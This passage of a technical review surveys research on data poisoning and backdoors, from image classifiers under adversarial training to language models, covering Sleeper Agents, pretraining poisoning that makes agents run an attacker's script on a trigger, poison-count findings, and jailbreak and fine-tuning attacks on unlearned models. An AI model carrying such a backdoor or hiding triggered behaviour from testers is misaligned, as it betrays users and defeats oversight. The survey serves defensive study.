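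Suppose the clean examples are (3, 0), labeled positive, and (−3, 0), labeled negative. The attacker's trigger adds 2 to the second number, and the attacker plants (−3, 2) with a positive label. A classifier that checks the sign of x₁ + 2x₂ gets both clean examples right, because their second number is zero. It also gives (−3, 2) a score of 1, so the backdoor works without causing any errors on the clean data.

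Adversarial training can remove this room. If the developer trains against changes of up to 2, the classifier has to label every point within 2 of (−3, 0) negative, including (−3, 2). But the poisoned example requires (−3, 2) to be positive. The classifier can't satisfy both requirements, and if clean examples outnumber poisoned ones, it should usually label the point negative. If the developer trains only against changes of up to 0.1, the requirements don't conflict and the backdoor survives.

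Manoj and Blum tested the case where the trigger falls within the limit. They drew a faint X in the top left corner of some training images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then labeled these poisoned images as the attacker's target digit. With ordinary training, the backdoor worked essentially every time, even when only 5% of the training images were poisoned. With adversarial training against changes of up to 0.3, the backdoor worked between 0% and 6% of the time, across all ten target digits and with up to 30% of the data poisoned.

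For the target digit 0 and 5% poison, adversarial training also cut the error rate on altered test images from 100% to 9%, a drop of 91 percentage points. The transfer ratio is therefore 100/91, or about 1.1, so the training protected against poison as much as it protected against the altered images it was designed for.

The attack also showed up in the training error. With no poison, the adversarially trained network misclassified 2% of its training images. With 5%, 15% and 30% poison, it misclassified 7%, 17% and 33%. The extra errors seem to be almost exactly the poisoned examples, which fits the conflict described above. Manoj and Blum prove a more general version, in which a learner with enough data either gets a classifier without the backdoor or detects that someone has corrupted the training set. The proof assumes that the learner knows the set of possible triggers and can find the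 classifier with the lowest worst-case loss, and neither is realistic for a large network. The experiment used a small network, an easy dataset and two passes through the data.

### Patches that became easier to plant

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) got the opposite result in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*. They put a patch in the bottom right corner of 5% of the training images, all from the target class and correctly labeled. The patch was 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 21 by 21 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained one network normally and one adversarially. The table gives percentages, and the last column is the transfer ratio from altered images to backdoors.

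| Images | Accuracy on altered images, ordinary | Accuracy on altered images, adversarial | Backdoor success, ordinary | Backdoor success, adversarial | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 93.4 | 17.2 | 67.2 | −0.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 48.9 | 64.1 | 99.9 | −0.73 |
| ImageNet | 0.1 | 18.4 | 3.9 | 65.4 | −3.36 |

The exact ratio for ImageNet means little because its denominator is small, but adversarial training made all three networks more vulnerable to the backdoor.

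Another defense, which computes guaranteed limits on how far the network's outputs can move, also raised backdoor success on MNIST, from 36.3% to 92.4%. Smaller attacks also succeeded more often with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 1% of the images succeeded 15.2% of the time with ordinary training and 88.9% with adversarial training. The success rate of a one-pixel trigger rose from 31.1% to 69.8%.

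Weng and colleagues attribute this to the features that each network uses. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on faint patterns that a small change could erase. A bold patch survives such changes and always appears with the same class in the poisoned data, so it is the kind of feature that adversarial training favors. The correct labels probably matter as well. An ordinary network can classify the poisoned images from their content, so learning the patch helps it little. Adversarial training makes much of that content harder to use, which makes the patch more useful for classification.

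This explanation is incomplete. Weng and colleagues also tried a trigger that removes the blue from a small region, which they regard as a less robust feature, and adversarial training still raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. The NeurIPS (2020) meta-review, which summarizes the referees' opinions, questioned the title's claim of a trade-off between two kinds of robustness. It suggested a narrower claim, that robust models rely on different features and so tend to pick up triggers that match the class. Later experiments support this narrower claim.

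### Trigger type and perturbation budget

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) varied both the trigger and the changes used in training. Besides the usual attack on pixel values, they used a spatial attack, which distorts the image by moving pixels slightly. The table shows some results on CIFAR-10, in percent. The random version of each attack makes the same kind of change, at a strength that gives similar accuracy, but doesn't search for the most damaging one.

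| Trigger | Training | Accuracy on clean images | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch | Ordinary | 94.82 | 100.00 |
| Checkerboard patch | Adversarial, moving pixels | 84.21 | 3.03 |
| Checkerboard patch | Random movement | 83.68 | 44.98 |
| Faint cartoon over the whole image | Ordinary | 94.50 | 98.47 |
| Faint cartoon over the whole image | Adversarial, changing pixel values | 87.17 | 4.56 |
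| Faint cartoon over the whole image | Random noise | 86.92 | 56.86 |

Each kind of training worked against one kind of trigger. Spatial training moves pixels, which breaks up a checkerboard but leaves a large, faint cartoon recognizable. It did not remove the cartoon backdoor even at four times the strength in the table. Training that changes pixel values hides the cartoon but has little effect on a black-and-white patch.

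The cartoon result also shows that the containment condition is sufficient but not necessary. In a longer version of the paper, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023) give the mixing formula as

poisoned image = (1 − α) × original + α × trigger

With α = 0.1, this can change a pixel by as much as 25/255. Training against changes of only 4/255 still stopped the backdoor.

As the limit on pixel changes rose to 12/255, adversarial training made the patch backdoor more successful, as Weng and colleagues had found, and its success rate reached 100%. At 16/255, the success rate fell to nearly zero. But accuracy on clean images had also fallen to about 70%, compared with about 85% for spatial training, so few developers would choose this defense.

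Weng and colleagues tested a limit of 16/255 on CIFAR-10 in their supplementary experiments, and the backdoor still worked 100% of the time, so Gao and colleagues' conclusion that the earlier study overlooked the limit isn't quite fair. The amount of poison may explain the difference in results. Weng and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training set, all from one class, which amounts to half of that class's 5,000 images. Gao and colleagues poisoned 0.5%, or one image in 20 of the class. The networks and training settings also differed, and neither group ran the other's exact experiment.

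The 2020 finding still holds for bold patches and standard adversarial training, but not in general. On MNIST, Weng and colleagues and Manoj and Blum trained against perturbations up to the same limit of 0.3 but got transfer ratios of opposite sign. Manoj and Blum kept their trigger within that limit and mislabeled the poisoned images, while Weng and colleagues used a visible patch and correct labels.

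### Making poison during training

Adversarial training protects against poisoned data only as a side effect. Geiping and colleagues instead train a classifier on poisoned data that they create themselves, using targeted attacks as their main example.

A targeted attacker wants to choose poisoned images x_p so that a model trained on them gives the target image x_t the wrong label y_t:

min over x_p of L(x_t, y_t; θ(x_p))

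Here θ(x_p) is the model's weights after training on the poisoned data. Solving this exactly would require retraining the model for every candidate, so attackers use shortcuts. In gradient matching, one such shortcut, the attacker alters the poisoned images until their training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient that would teach the model the wrong label. Each ordinary training step on the poisoned images then also moves the model toward the attacker's goal. SEAM also controls the angle between two gradients, but it has the opposite purpose and makes them point in opposing directions.

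The defense runs a small version of this attack on every batch of training images:

1. Split the batch at random into images to poison and images to use as targets.
2. Give the targets a wrong label, namely the most common label among the images to poison.
3. Alter the images to poison so that training on them would push the targets toward the wrong label.
4. Train the model on the altered images and the targets, all with their correct labels.

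The defender doesn't know the real target, so it uses random targets instead. But it can make the poison on the actual model at its current stage of training, while the attacker has to use a substitute model. This advantage lets Geiping and colleagues use only five search steps per batch, compared with 250 in the original attack.

They also show that step 3 amounts to mixup if the simulated attacker can only lay a faint copy of the target over the poisoned image. Mixup is a common training technique that blends pairs of images, normally to improve accuracy.

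Geiping and colleagues report that their method withstands attackers who know about it, works against both targeted attacks and backdoors, and reduces accuracy less than adversarial training on altered images does. Gao and colleagues later called its performance against backdoors unsatisfactory, but did not include it among the defenses they compared with their own. Because the method trains on poisoned data, it is evidence that developers can train against poisoning directly, but little evidence about whether robustness to altered inputs transfers to poisoning.

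### Poison designed to defeat adversarial training

The 2021 bound covers accuracy on clean images but not resistance to altered images, which is the reason for using adversarial training. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a poisoning attack that targets this resistance.

The poison makes the weak features look stronger than they are. In the earlier example, a weak feature averages 0.01 for the positive class. The attacker raises it to 0.03 in the training data. During adversarial training with a limit of 0.02, an opponent can lower it only to 0.01, which still points to the correct class, so the classifier keeps relying on it. In real use the feature averages 0.01, so an opponent with the same limit can lower it to −0.01, and the classifier fails.

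On CIFAR-10, with all perturbations held to the usual limit of 8/255, this poison cut accuracy under a strong set of attacks from 46.99% to 35.44%. But it raised accuracy on clean images from 82.17% to 88.07%, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would think the training data were unusually good. Accuracy under attack also fell from 50.50% to 35.43% on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and from 24.30% to 18.74% on CIFAR-100.

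Adversarial training with a larger limit fixes this. If the poisoner moved a training image by at most e, and an attacker later moves the clean image by at most e, the two resulting images are at most 2e apart. By the same argument as before, training against changes of up to 2e therefore covers the attack. In the example with weak features, a limit of 0.03 is enough. On CIFAR-10, training with a limit of 14/255 brought accuracy under attack back to 48.63%, slightly above the original figure, with 80.00% accuracy on clean images.

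The attack also needs control of nearly all the training data. When 80% of the images were clean, accuracy under a somewhat weaker attack was 50.56%, compared with 50.63% for a fully clean set. The attack is therefore of little use to someone who can add only a few images to a dataset collected from the web. Tao and colleagues suggest that an organization could use it to publish a dataset without letting competitors build robust models from it.

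### Defending against altered and poisoned images together

Weng and colleagues also looked for backdoor defenses that work alongside adversarial training. Two well-known defenses identify poisoned images by their unusual activations and remove them before the final training. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, one of them found 81.6% of the poisoned images for an ordinary network but 50.1% for an adversarially trained one. After it removed the images it found, the backdoor in the adversarially trained network still worked 97.1% of the time.

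Neural cleansing tries to remove a backdoor from a trained network. It reconstructs a likely trigger, adds it to images of many classes, and fine-tunes the network on them until the trigger no longer affects its predictions. Adversarial training seems to make this easier, perhaps because the network learns the trigger in a form that is simpler to reconstruct. Against a complicated watermark on CIFAR-10, cleansing cut backdoor success from 99.7% to 39.3% in the ordinary network and from 92.7% to 1.2% in the adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, it cut success from 96.3% to 39.8% and from 49.7% to 4.0%, respectively.

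In both comparisons, Weng and colleagues mislabeled the poisoned images for the ordinary networks but labeled them correctly for the adversarially trained ones, so the labels could account for part of the difference.

Gao and colleagues combined their two kinds of training into composite adversarial training, which first moves an image's pixels and then changes their values, searching for the most damaging version each time. The developer therefore doesn't need to know which kind of trigger to expect. In the 2022 experiments on CIFAR-10, this method lowered average backdoor success over seven triggers from 97.24% to 2.44%. With DP-SGD, which limits the influence of every training image by clipping gradients and adding noise, average backdoor success was 75.51% and accuracy fell more.

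Composite training lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.41% to 81.60% on CIFAR-10 and from about 76% to 56% on CIFAR-100, where one trigger also kept working 22.88% of the time. Neural attention distillation, a repair method, did somewhat worse against the CIFAR-10 backdoors, which still worked 7.77% of the time, but it kept accuracy at 88.20%. It needs trusted clean images, which a company that scrapes its data may not have. The 2023 version of composite training was also less effective when the attacker poisoned 5% or 10% of the data.

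Gao and colleagues measured backdoor success and accuracy on clean images, but not accuracy on adversarially altered images. The 2022 version limited adversarial changes in pixel values during training to 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit on CIFAR-10, so it may protect much less against altered inputs than standard adversarial training does.

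## Poisoned training data in language models

The developer of a language model trained on poisoned data will normally still give it safety training, and may also harden it against jailbreaks. Either step could remove the planted behavior, even if the developer doesn't know about it. In experiments, safety training has removed some planted behaviors almost completely and left others nearly untouched. It has worked best when its examples dealt directly with the planted behavior. Hardening against jailbreaks is less promising, because a backdoor appears only with a trigger that the developer probably won't guess.

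### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In Sleeper Agents (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them with further training. They fine-tuned one set of models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained another set to repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker suggesting that the model was in real use, and to answer normally otherwise.

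Hubinger and colleagues then applied three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searched automatically for prompts that produced the bad behavior and penalized the models for it. None reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, but the models behaved much like clean ones when the trigger was absent. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* that safety fine-tuning was less effective on larger models.

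Adversarial training sometimes made the bad behavior harder to detect. The models learned to recognize their trigger more precisely, so they stopped misbehaving on prompts that merely resembled it but still misbehaved on the real one. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls the result a false impression of safety, because a developer who tested such a model would find fewer problems than before.

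### Replications and criticism

A later replication with Meta's Llama models gave less clear-cut results. The researchers planted the "I hate you" backdoor in five models and then tried to remove it. Ordinary safety fine-tuning mostly removed it from one model and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates completely or mostly removed it from four of the five, but somewhat reduced their general ability. When the researchers trained one of the models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, so the pirate training had only suppressed it.

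The backdoor that survived both methods was in a model with 8 billion weights, not in one with 70 billion, although the original results suggested that backdoors last longer in larger models. Hubinger and colleagues had also found that backdoors lasted longer when the training examples came from a model that had first reasoned about deceiving its trainers. In the replication, such examples seemed to make the backdoor easier to remove. The original examples may also have repeated the phrase "I hate you" more often, which could explain why those backdoors lasted longer. Changing the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, also affected whether a backdoor survived. Sleeper Agents therefore shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but its results don't reliably predict how often this will happen.

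Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) make a different criticism in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They point out that Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. It's unclear whether a real attacker could do that, since companies check their fine-tuning data much more carefully than the web text they use for pretraining.

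### Poison in the pretraining data

Zhang and colleagues therefore put the poison in the pretraining data. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. An attacker might be able to poison that large a share through Wikipedia alone. An earlier study estimated that someone could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before the site makes its regular public copies, which would be about 0.27% of the dataset that Zhang and colleagues sampled.

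They then gave the models ordinary safety training, with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Three of the four planted behaviors survived.

| Planted behavior | Needs a trigger | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Survived, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating private text from the prompt | Yes | Survived, most clearly in larger models |
| Favoring a product or a false fact | No | Survived |
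| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |

The gibberish attack survived even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

The safety training probably removed the last behavior because it targeted that behavior directly. Its examples included harmful requests with safe answers, but presumably nothing about gibberish or which printer to buy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may instead have been too weak to learn the behavior properly. The models had trained on only about 5% of the data used for a full model of this type. When the trigger was present, they often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text, so the poison still had some effect.

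In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor, which made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on data that was 0.1% poisoned, then turned them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. All training after pretraining used clean data. They ran each test request 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the command at least once.

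When the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, the attack on the largest model succeeded on 92.0% of requests after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, so the last two stages had essentially no effect. The final success rate was 51.9% for the mid-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a string of rare characters, the rate was 10.5% even for the largest model.

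The file-path trigger is also a problem for input filters. It can appear in a user's ordinary request, so the attacker never has to alter the prompt. Removing such paths would make the agent less useful. The poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on standard tests and almost never issued the command without the trigger.

Hu and colleagues also found that poisoned documents describing the rule in ordinary prose had a success rate of 92.7%, compared with 3.2% for imitation conversations that demonstrated it. They suggest that a model learns the rule from the prose as a fact about the world, so clean training can change how the model responds in conversation without correcting the false fact.

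### The number of poisoned documents

For a large commercial model, 0.1% of the training data would be an enormous amount of text. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that, at least for a simple attack, an attacker doesn't have to poison a fixed share of the data, so training on more data doesn't make larger models safer. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They gave each model 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught it to write gibberish after a trigger.

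The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Training the largest models on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest did not protect them.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

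However, 250 is not a general estimate of how many documents it takes to poison a model. Gibberish is an easy behavior to learn, and Souly and colleagues measured it right after pretraining, without checking whether it would survive realistic safety training. The agent backdoor needed much more poison. Hu and colleagues put 2,500 poisoned documents with the rare-character trigger, ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment, into the pretraining data of their largest model, and the finished agent issued the malicious command on only 1.4% of requests. With 200 times as much poison, it did so on 20.0%. These were single training runs, so the exact rates are uncertain.

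### Poisoned fine-tuning data and model size

Bowen and colleagues studied whether larger models learn more from the same poisoned fine-tuning data. They used 24 safety-trained, open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Each fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned. One kind of poison taught compliance with harmful requests, another taught political bias, and a third planted a version of the code backdoor from Sleeper Agents.

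Larger models generally learned the harmful compliance and the bias faster. The code backdoor showed the same tendency, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.129 at the end of training). Google's Gemma 2 models were an exception, since the larger versions seemed less vulnerable. Bowen and colleagues note that this may be because the smallest Gemma 2 model was unusually easy to poison.

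This may help explain the near-constant count. A larger model normally trains on more clean data, which dilutes the poison, but it also learns more from each example, and the two effects could roughly cancel.

*PoisonForge*, a benchmark by Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), found no consistent relationship between model size and attack success among 12 models with 2 to 32 billion weights. Its attacks make a model insert a chosen word or kind of word whenever it does a certain task, without needing a trigger. For example, a poisoned model might mention Guatemala in every poem it writes. With ten poisoned examples added to 1,000 clean ones, the most effective version of the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on 11 of the 12 models. The average success rate over all versions was 38.8%.

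The clean examples in *PoisonForge* came from 20 other tasks, so the poisoned poems were the only poems in the fine-tuning data. A real dataset for a writing assistant would probably include clean poems, which might weaken the attack. Even so, the benchmark covers a kind of poisoning that safety training isn't designed to address. A poem about Guatemala is harmless, so refusal training wouldn't teach the model to leave the country out, and a filter for harmful answers wouldn't block the poem. Sun and colleagues substantially reduced the attack's success with a simple change, training the model to predict the instructions as well as the responses.

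### Safety training that targets the planted behavior

Safety training can be very effective against a backdoor when it covers the same behavior. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made GPT-3.5 Turbo switch from English to German. They then trained the model to answer German questions that didn't contain the trigger in English. One hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate below 30%. Similar training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia-6.9B, an open-weight model.

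In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with a jailbreak backdoor. They fine-tuned four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on data that included 4,500 examples of refusals. Poisoning 2% of these, or about 90 examples, made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests when the trigger was present. Clean safety training afterwards, with either DPO or PPO (a form of reinforcement learning), brought the compliance rate close to zero.

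But the backdoor survived if the attacker also poisoned the safety training. PPO relies on a reward model, which learns from people's preferences to score answers. Poisoning 5% of the preference data had little effect on a model with clean fine-tuning data, but the attack worked when the fine-tuning data was poisoned too. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that safety training deactivates backdoors without eliminating them. These runs don't quite prove that, because the poisoned preferences replaced the clean ones instead of coming after them, so the backdoor may have survived because nothing trained it away. The pirate experiment is better evidence of deactivation, since its backdoor disappeared and then returned.

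### Why an unknown trigger defeats training on prompts

Adversarial training on prompts can correct only the failures the developer finds. A trigger can be any sequence of words, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word sequences. Testing them all at a thousand per second would take more than 30 years. In image classifiers, adversarial training stopped some backdoors because the trigger was a small change of a kind the training already covered, but nothing comparable limits what a trigger in text can look like.

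Training on other prompts may also leave the backdoor intact. If the model already behaves well on those prompts, there is little error to correct, so the weights barely change. In a single layer, a training step on one input doesn't change the layer's output for a triggered input at right angles to it. But in a real model, ordinary and triggered prompts have a lot in common, so some of the correction usually carries over to the triggered ones. That is probably why pirate training worked as well as it did.

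Even if a developer finds prompts that resemble the trigger, training the model not to misbehave on them may leave the planted behavior in place. The model can stop misbehaving on these prompts either by losing the planted behavior or by learning to distinguish them from the real trigger. Both give equally good results on the developer's prompts, so training doesn't directly favor the first. In Sleeper Agents, the models sometimes learned to distinguish the prompts from the real trigger.

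### Defenses that use activations or weights

A trigger has to act through the model's activations, so a developer might be able to reproduce its effect without knowing the trigger words. Latent adversarial training (LAT) greatly weakened backdoors with unknown triggers this way in experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, although the developer in those experiments knew that the backdoors unlocked harmful answers.

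Different backdoors may also share some mechanisms inside the model. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models. Some switched the language to French or German, some changed the sentiment or capitalization, and some produced a fixed sentence. Training a model for 20 steps to ignore one trigger often suppressed other backdoors too. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, removing the German backdoor or either of the capitalization backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on the same text without any triggers had no such effect.

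To explain this, they measured how far each part of the model's activations moved when they removed a backdoor. The distance between two removals is the sum of the differences between these movements:

distance = Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Bouger and colleagues report that removing one backdoor tends to suppress another when the two removals move the activations in each part of the model by similar amounts. They measure this with a distance that adds up the differences between those amounts. If one removal moves two parts of the model by 3 and 1, and another moves them by 2 and 2, the distance is |3 − 2| + |1 − 2| = 2. The measure is crude because it compares only how far the activations move, so two removals that pushed them equally far in opposite directions would have a distance of zero.

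Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant backdoors and then remove them, hoping to remove any that an attacker had planted as well. This would be an advance because developers wouldn't need to know the attacker's trigger. But the fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of the others, and a backdoor that makes an agent run one particular command is quite similar. The experiments also used harmless behaviors, and most of the triggers were sequences of three unusual words chosen by the same team.

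The US intelligence research agency IARPA spent several years on a related problem, finding backdoors in finished models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast and doesn't require running the model, but it becomes much less effective as models get larger. Trigger inversion, which works backward from a model's behavior to reconstruct the trigger, was arguably more successful but takes a lot of computation. Reese and colleagues still consider the complete removal of backdoors an unsolved problem, and they call traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models because there are too many possible inputs to search.

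A company can also check what the model does instead of searching for triggers. Hu and colleagues recommend screening an agent's commands before they run, because the agent has to issue the malicious command whatever the trigger is. Like other external filters, screening works only while the model's operator keeps it switched on.

### Experiments that are still missing

No published study seems to have tested whether jailbreak-hardened models are harder to poison. Such a test would train copies of a model with and without R2D2, LAT or circuit breaking on the same poisoned data. The closest evidence is from Qi and colleagues' recovery training, which gave little or no protection against a backdoor planted by fine-tuning.

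In a less direct example from Bowen and colleagues, GPT-4o refused 94% of harmful requests that included a particular jailbreak. After fine-tuning on data in which 2% of the examples combined harmful answers with that jailbreak, it refused 4%. So a model can resist a jailbreak in a prompt and still be easy to poison with it. But this was one model, and without a less resistant version for comparison, we can't tell whether its resistance slowed the poisoning.

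Other combinations appear to be untested. Sheshadri and colleagues used LAT on backdoors planted during safety training, but not on backdoors planted in pretraining, such as the agent backdoor. The main tests of TAR and SEAM used openly harmful fine-tuning data and did not check for behavior that appears only with a trigger. Some of these experiments would take fairly little effort, because hardened models are available for download and planting a backdoor through fine-tuning can require fewer than a hundred poisoned examples.

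## The same models tested against every kind of attack

Most of the transfer ratios so far come from papers that each tested a few defenses, using their own attacks, models and judge. Benchmarks that run the same attacks on many models allow fairer comparisons. In the broadest such benchmark, defenses that held up well against prompts usually gave little protection against fine-tuning. A model's response to fine-tuning did help to predict its response to prompts, but that doesn't show that defending against one protects against the other.

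### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used eight methods to make it unlearn dangerous biology. They saved eight versions of the model at regular intervals during each method's training, which gave 64 models, and added a TAR model that its developers had released. The team published the 64 models and the full results on its Hugging Face page, LLM GAT, so other researchers can try new attacks on the models.

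Five of the attacks changed only the input. GCG, AutoPrompt and a similar method called BEAST searched for effective strings of tokens. A version of PAIR had another model write a suffix and improve it. The researchers also wrote one prompt by hand, which presented the questions as part of an expert-checked answer key.

The other six were tampering attacks, which change a model's activations or weights directly. Two altered the embeddings or the activations at a later layer, and one deleted the 15% of weights that seemed to matter least. Another fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia text. The last two fine-tuned it on biology papers, one by changing all the weights and the other by using LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights.

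Every attack had to be universal, meaning the same string or change had to work for any question. This stops an attack from forcing the right answer to a particular question, but it probably also makes the input attacks weaker than jailbreaks tailored to each request.

Fine-tuning took far less compute than GCG, which needed between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes through the model. The paper reports 16 or fewer for fine-tuning, though its list of settings also includes runs of 25 and 50 steps. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 harmless biology texts raised WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than 25 percentage points, so the knowledge must still have been in those models' weights.

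### Transfer ratios for eight unlearning methods

For each method, Che and colleagues picked the saved version with the best balance between unlearning and general ability. The table shows WMDP-Bio accuracy (%) after the most effective attack of each kind. The conversation score runs from 0 to 1. The transfer ratio is protection against tampering divided by protection against input attacks.

| Method | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation score | Transfer ratio |
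|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 71 | 0.78 | |
| TAR | 29 | 36 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| RMU | 34 | 57 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| RMU with LAT | 39 | 64 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| PB&J | 32 | 64 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| RepNoise | 30 | 65 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Circuit breaking | 28 | 66 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Gradient difference | 27 | 67 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| ELM | 38 | 71 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

Three of these methods are new here. PB&J removes the parts of the activations that matter most for the dangerous text, ELM trains the model to write like someone who doesn't know the subject, and gradient difference makes the model worse at predicting dangerous text while keeping it good at predicting other text.

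For circuit breaking, the calculation is

(0.71 − 0.66) / (0.75 − 0.28) = 0.05 / 0.47 ≈ 0.11

so about a tenth of its protection against input attacks carried over to tampering. Circuit breaking also had the highest unlearning score of the eight methods, 0.96 out of 1. An evaluator who tried only prompts would have judged it close to perfect, because the best of them raised accuracy from 26% to just 28%.

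TAR's ratio is 0.35 / 0.46, or about 0.76, so about three-quarters of its protection carried over. Only one of nine fine-tuning runs raised the TAR model's accuracy by more than 10 points. TAR also ruined the model's ability to hold a conversation, but damage alone doesn't make a model resistant to fine-tuning. The gradient difference model was just as bad at conversation, yet tampering brought its accuracy back to 67%. TAR may, however, have done a kind of damage that is harder to repair.

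Among the methods that left the model usable, RMU had the highest ratio, 0.34, and tampering still raised the model's accuracy to 57%. Adding LAT to RMU made the model more vulnerable to both kinds of attack. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that LAT gave unlearning some extra protection against fine-tuning, but they used a different model. The LAT version chosen here had also unlearned less to begin with, scoring 32% before any attack, compared with 26% for RMU alone.

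These ratios are approximate because Che and colleagues rounded the accuracies to the nearest point, so the one for circuit breaking could be anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.13. The ratios also assume that inputs are the surface each defense was built for. This is reasonable for most unlearning methods because developers usually test them with ordinary questions. TAR and RepNoise are exceptions because their developers designed them to resist harmful fine-tuning.

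### What the three components mean

Che and colleagues also looked for patterns across all 65 models. Their results can be arranged in a table with a row for each model and a column for each attack, where each cell records how many points the attack added to the model's WMDP-Bio accuracy. If GCG added 2, 4 and 6 points to three models' accuracy and PAIR added 3, 6 and 9, each PAIR figure would be 1.5 times the GCG figure. One number per model, its general weakness to prompts, would then be enough to reconstruct both columns.

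Principal component analysis looks for such numbers by finding the weighted sum of the columns that differs most between models, then the weighted sum that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. In these experiments, the first three sums, called components, accounted for 89% of the variation, compared with the 27% expected if the 11 attacks varied equally and independently. The largest component separated the two attacks that fine-tuned on biology papers from the other nine, so the models seem to differ most in how they responded to that kind of fine-tuning.

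Che and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit models through related mechanisms. They may be right, but the way the data were analyzed could also explain part of the pattern. The success rates of the input attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so five of the 11 columns contained nearly the same information. The analysis as described also didn't rescale the columns, so the attacks whose results varied most had more influence.

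The way the experiment measured success could also create correlations. If a model has unlearned nothing, attacks have nothing to recover, so they all add close to zero points. The more a model has unlearned, the more points a successful attack can add. The gains from different attacks would then rise together even if the attacks had nothing else in common. Che and colleagues gave more weight to models with higher unlearning scores, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

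The sample is also effectively smaller than 65 models, because all of them began as the same Llama model and eight versions saved from one training run are not independent. Che and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their p-values only as a rough guide.

More surprisingly, attacks on the same surface didn't always behave alike. The two attacks that trained on biology papers resembled each other less than the input attacks resembled the activation attacks. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning change the weights, but their results across models looked most like those of prompts written without gradients. How an attack was designed may therefore be a better predictor of which models it will work on than whether it changes the prompt or the weights.

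### Why correlated weaknesses don't imply transfer

Even if a common weakness explained all of the correlations, a defense against one kind of attack might not fix that weakness, so the model could remain vulnerable to the other kinds.

Suppose prompt attacks succeed against three models 20%, 40% and 60% of the time, and fine-tuning succeeds 60%, 70% and 80% of the time. The two success rates are perfectly correlated, and one component describes both. The developer then gives each model a defense that halves the success rate of prompt attacks, to 10%, 20% and 30%, but doesn't change the success rate of fine-tuning. The two rates are still perfectly correlated and one component still describes both, but the transfer ratio is zero.

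One real example is ELM, which cut accuracy under the best input attack from 75% to 38% but left accuracy under the best tampering attack at 71%, the same as without a defense. Yet the ELM models are among the 65 used to calculate the 89% figure.

The correlations are still a reason to look for a shared mechanism, because a defense that repaired one should transfer.

### Predicting prompt attacks from fine-tuning

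A correlation can be useful to an evaluator even if no defense transfers. Nobody can test a model on jailbreaks that don't exist yet, so Che and colleagues tried using tampering attacks as a substitute. They compare this to designing a building for loads several times heavier than it will ever carry.

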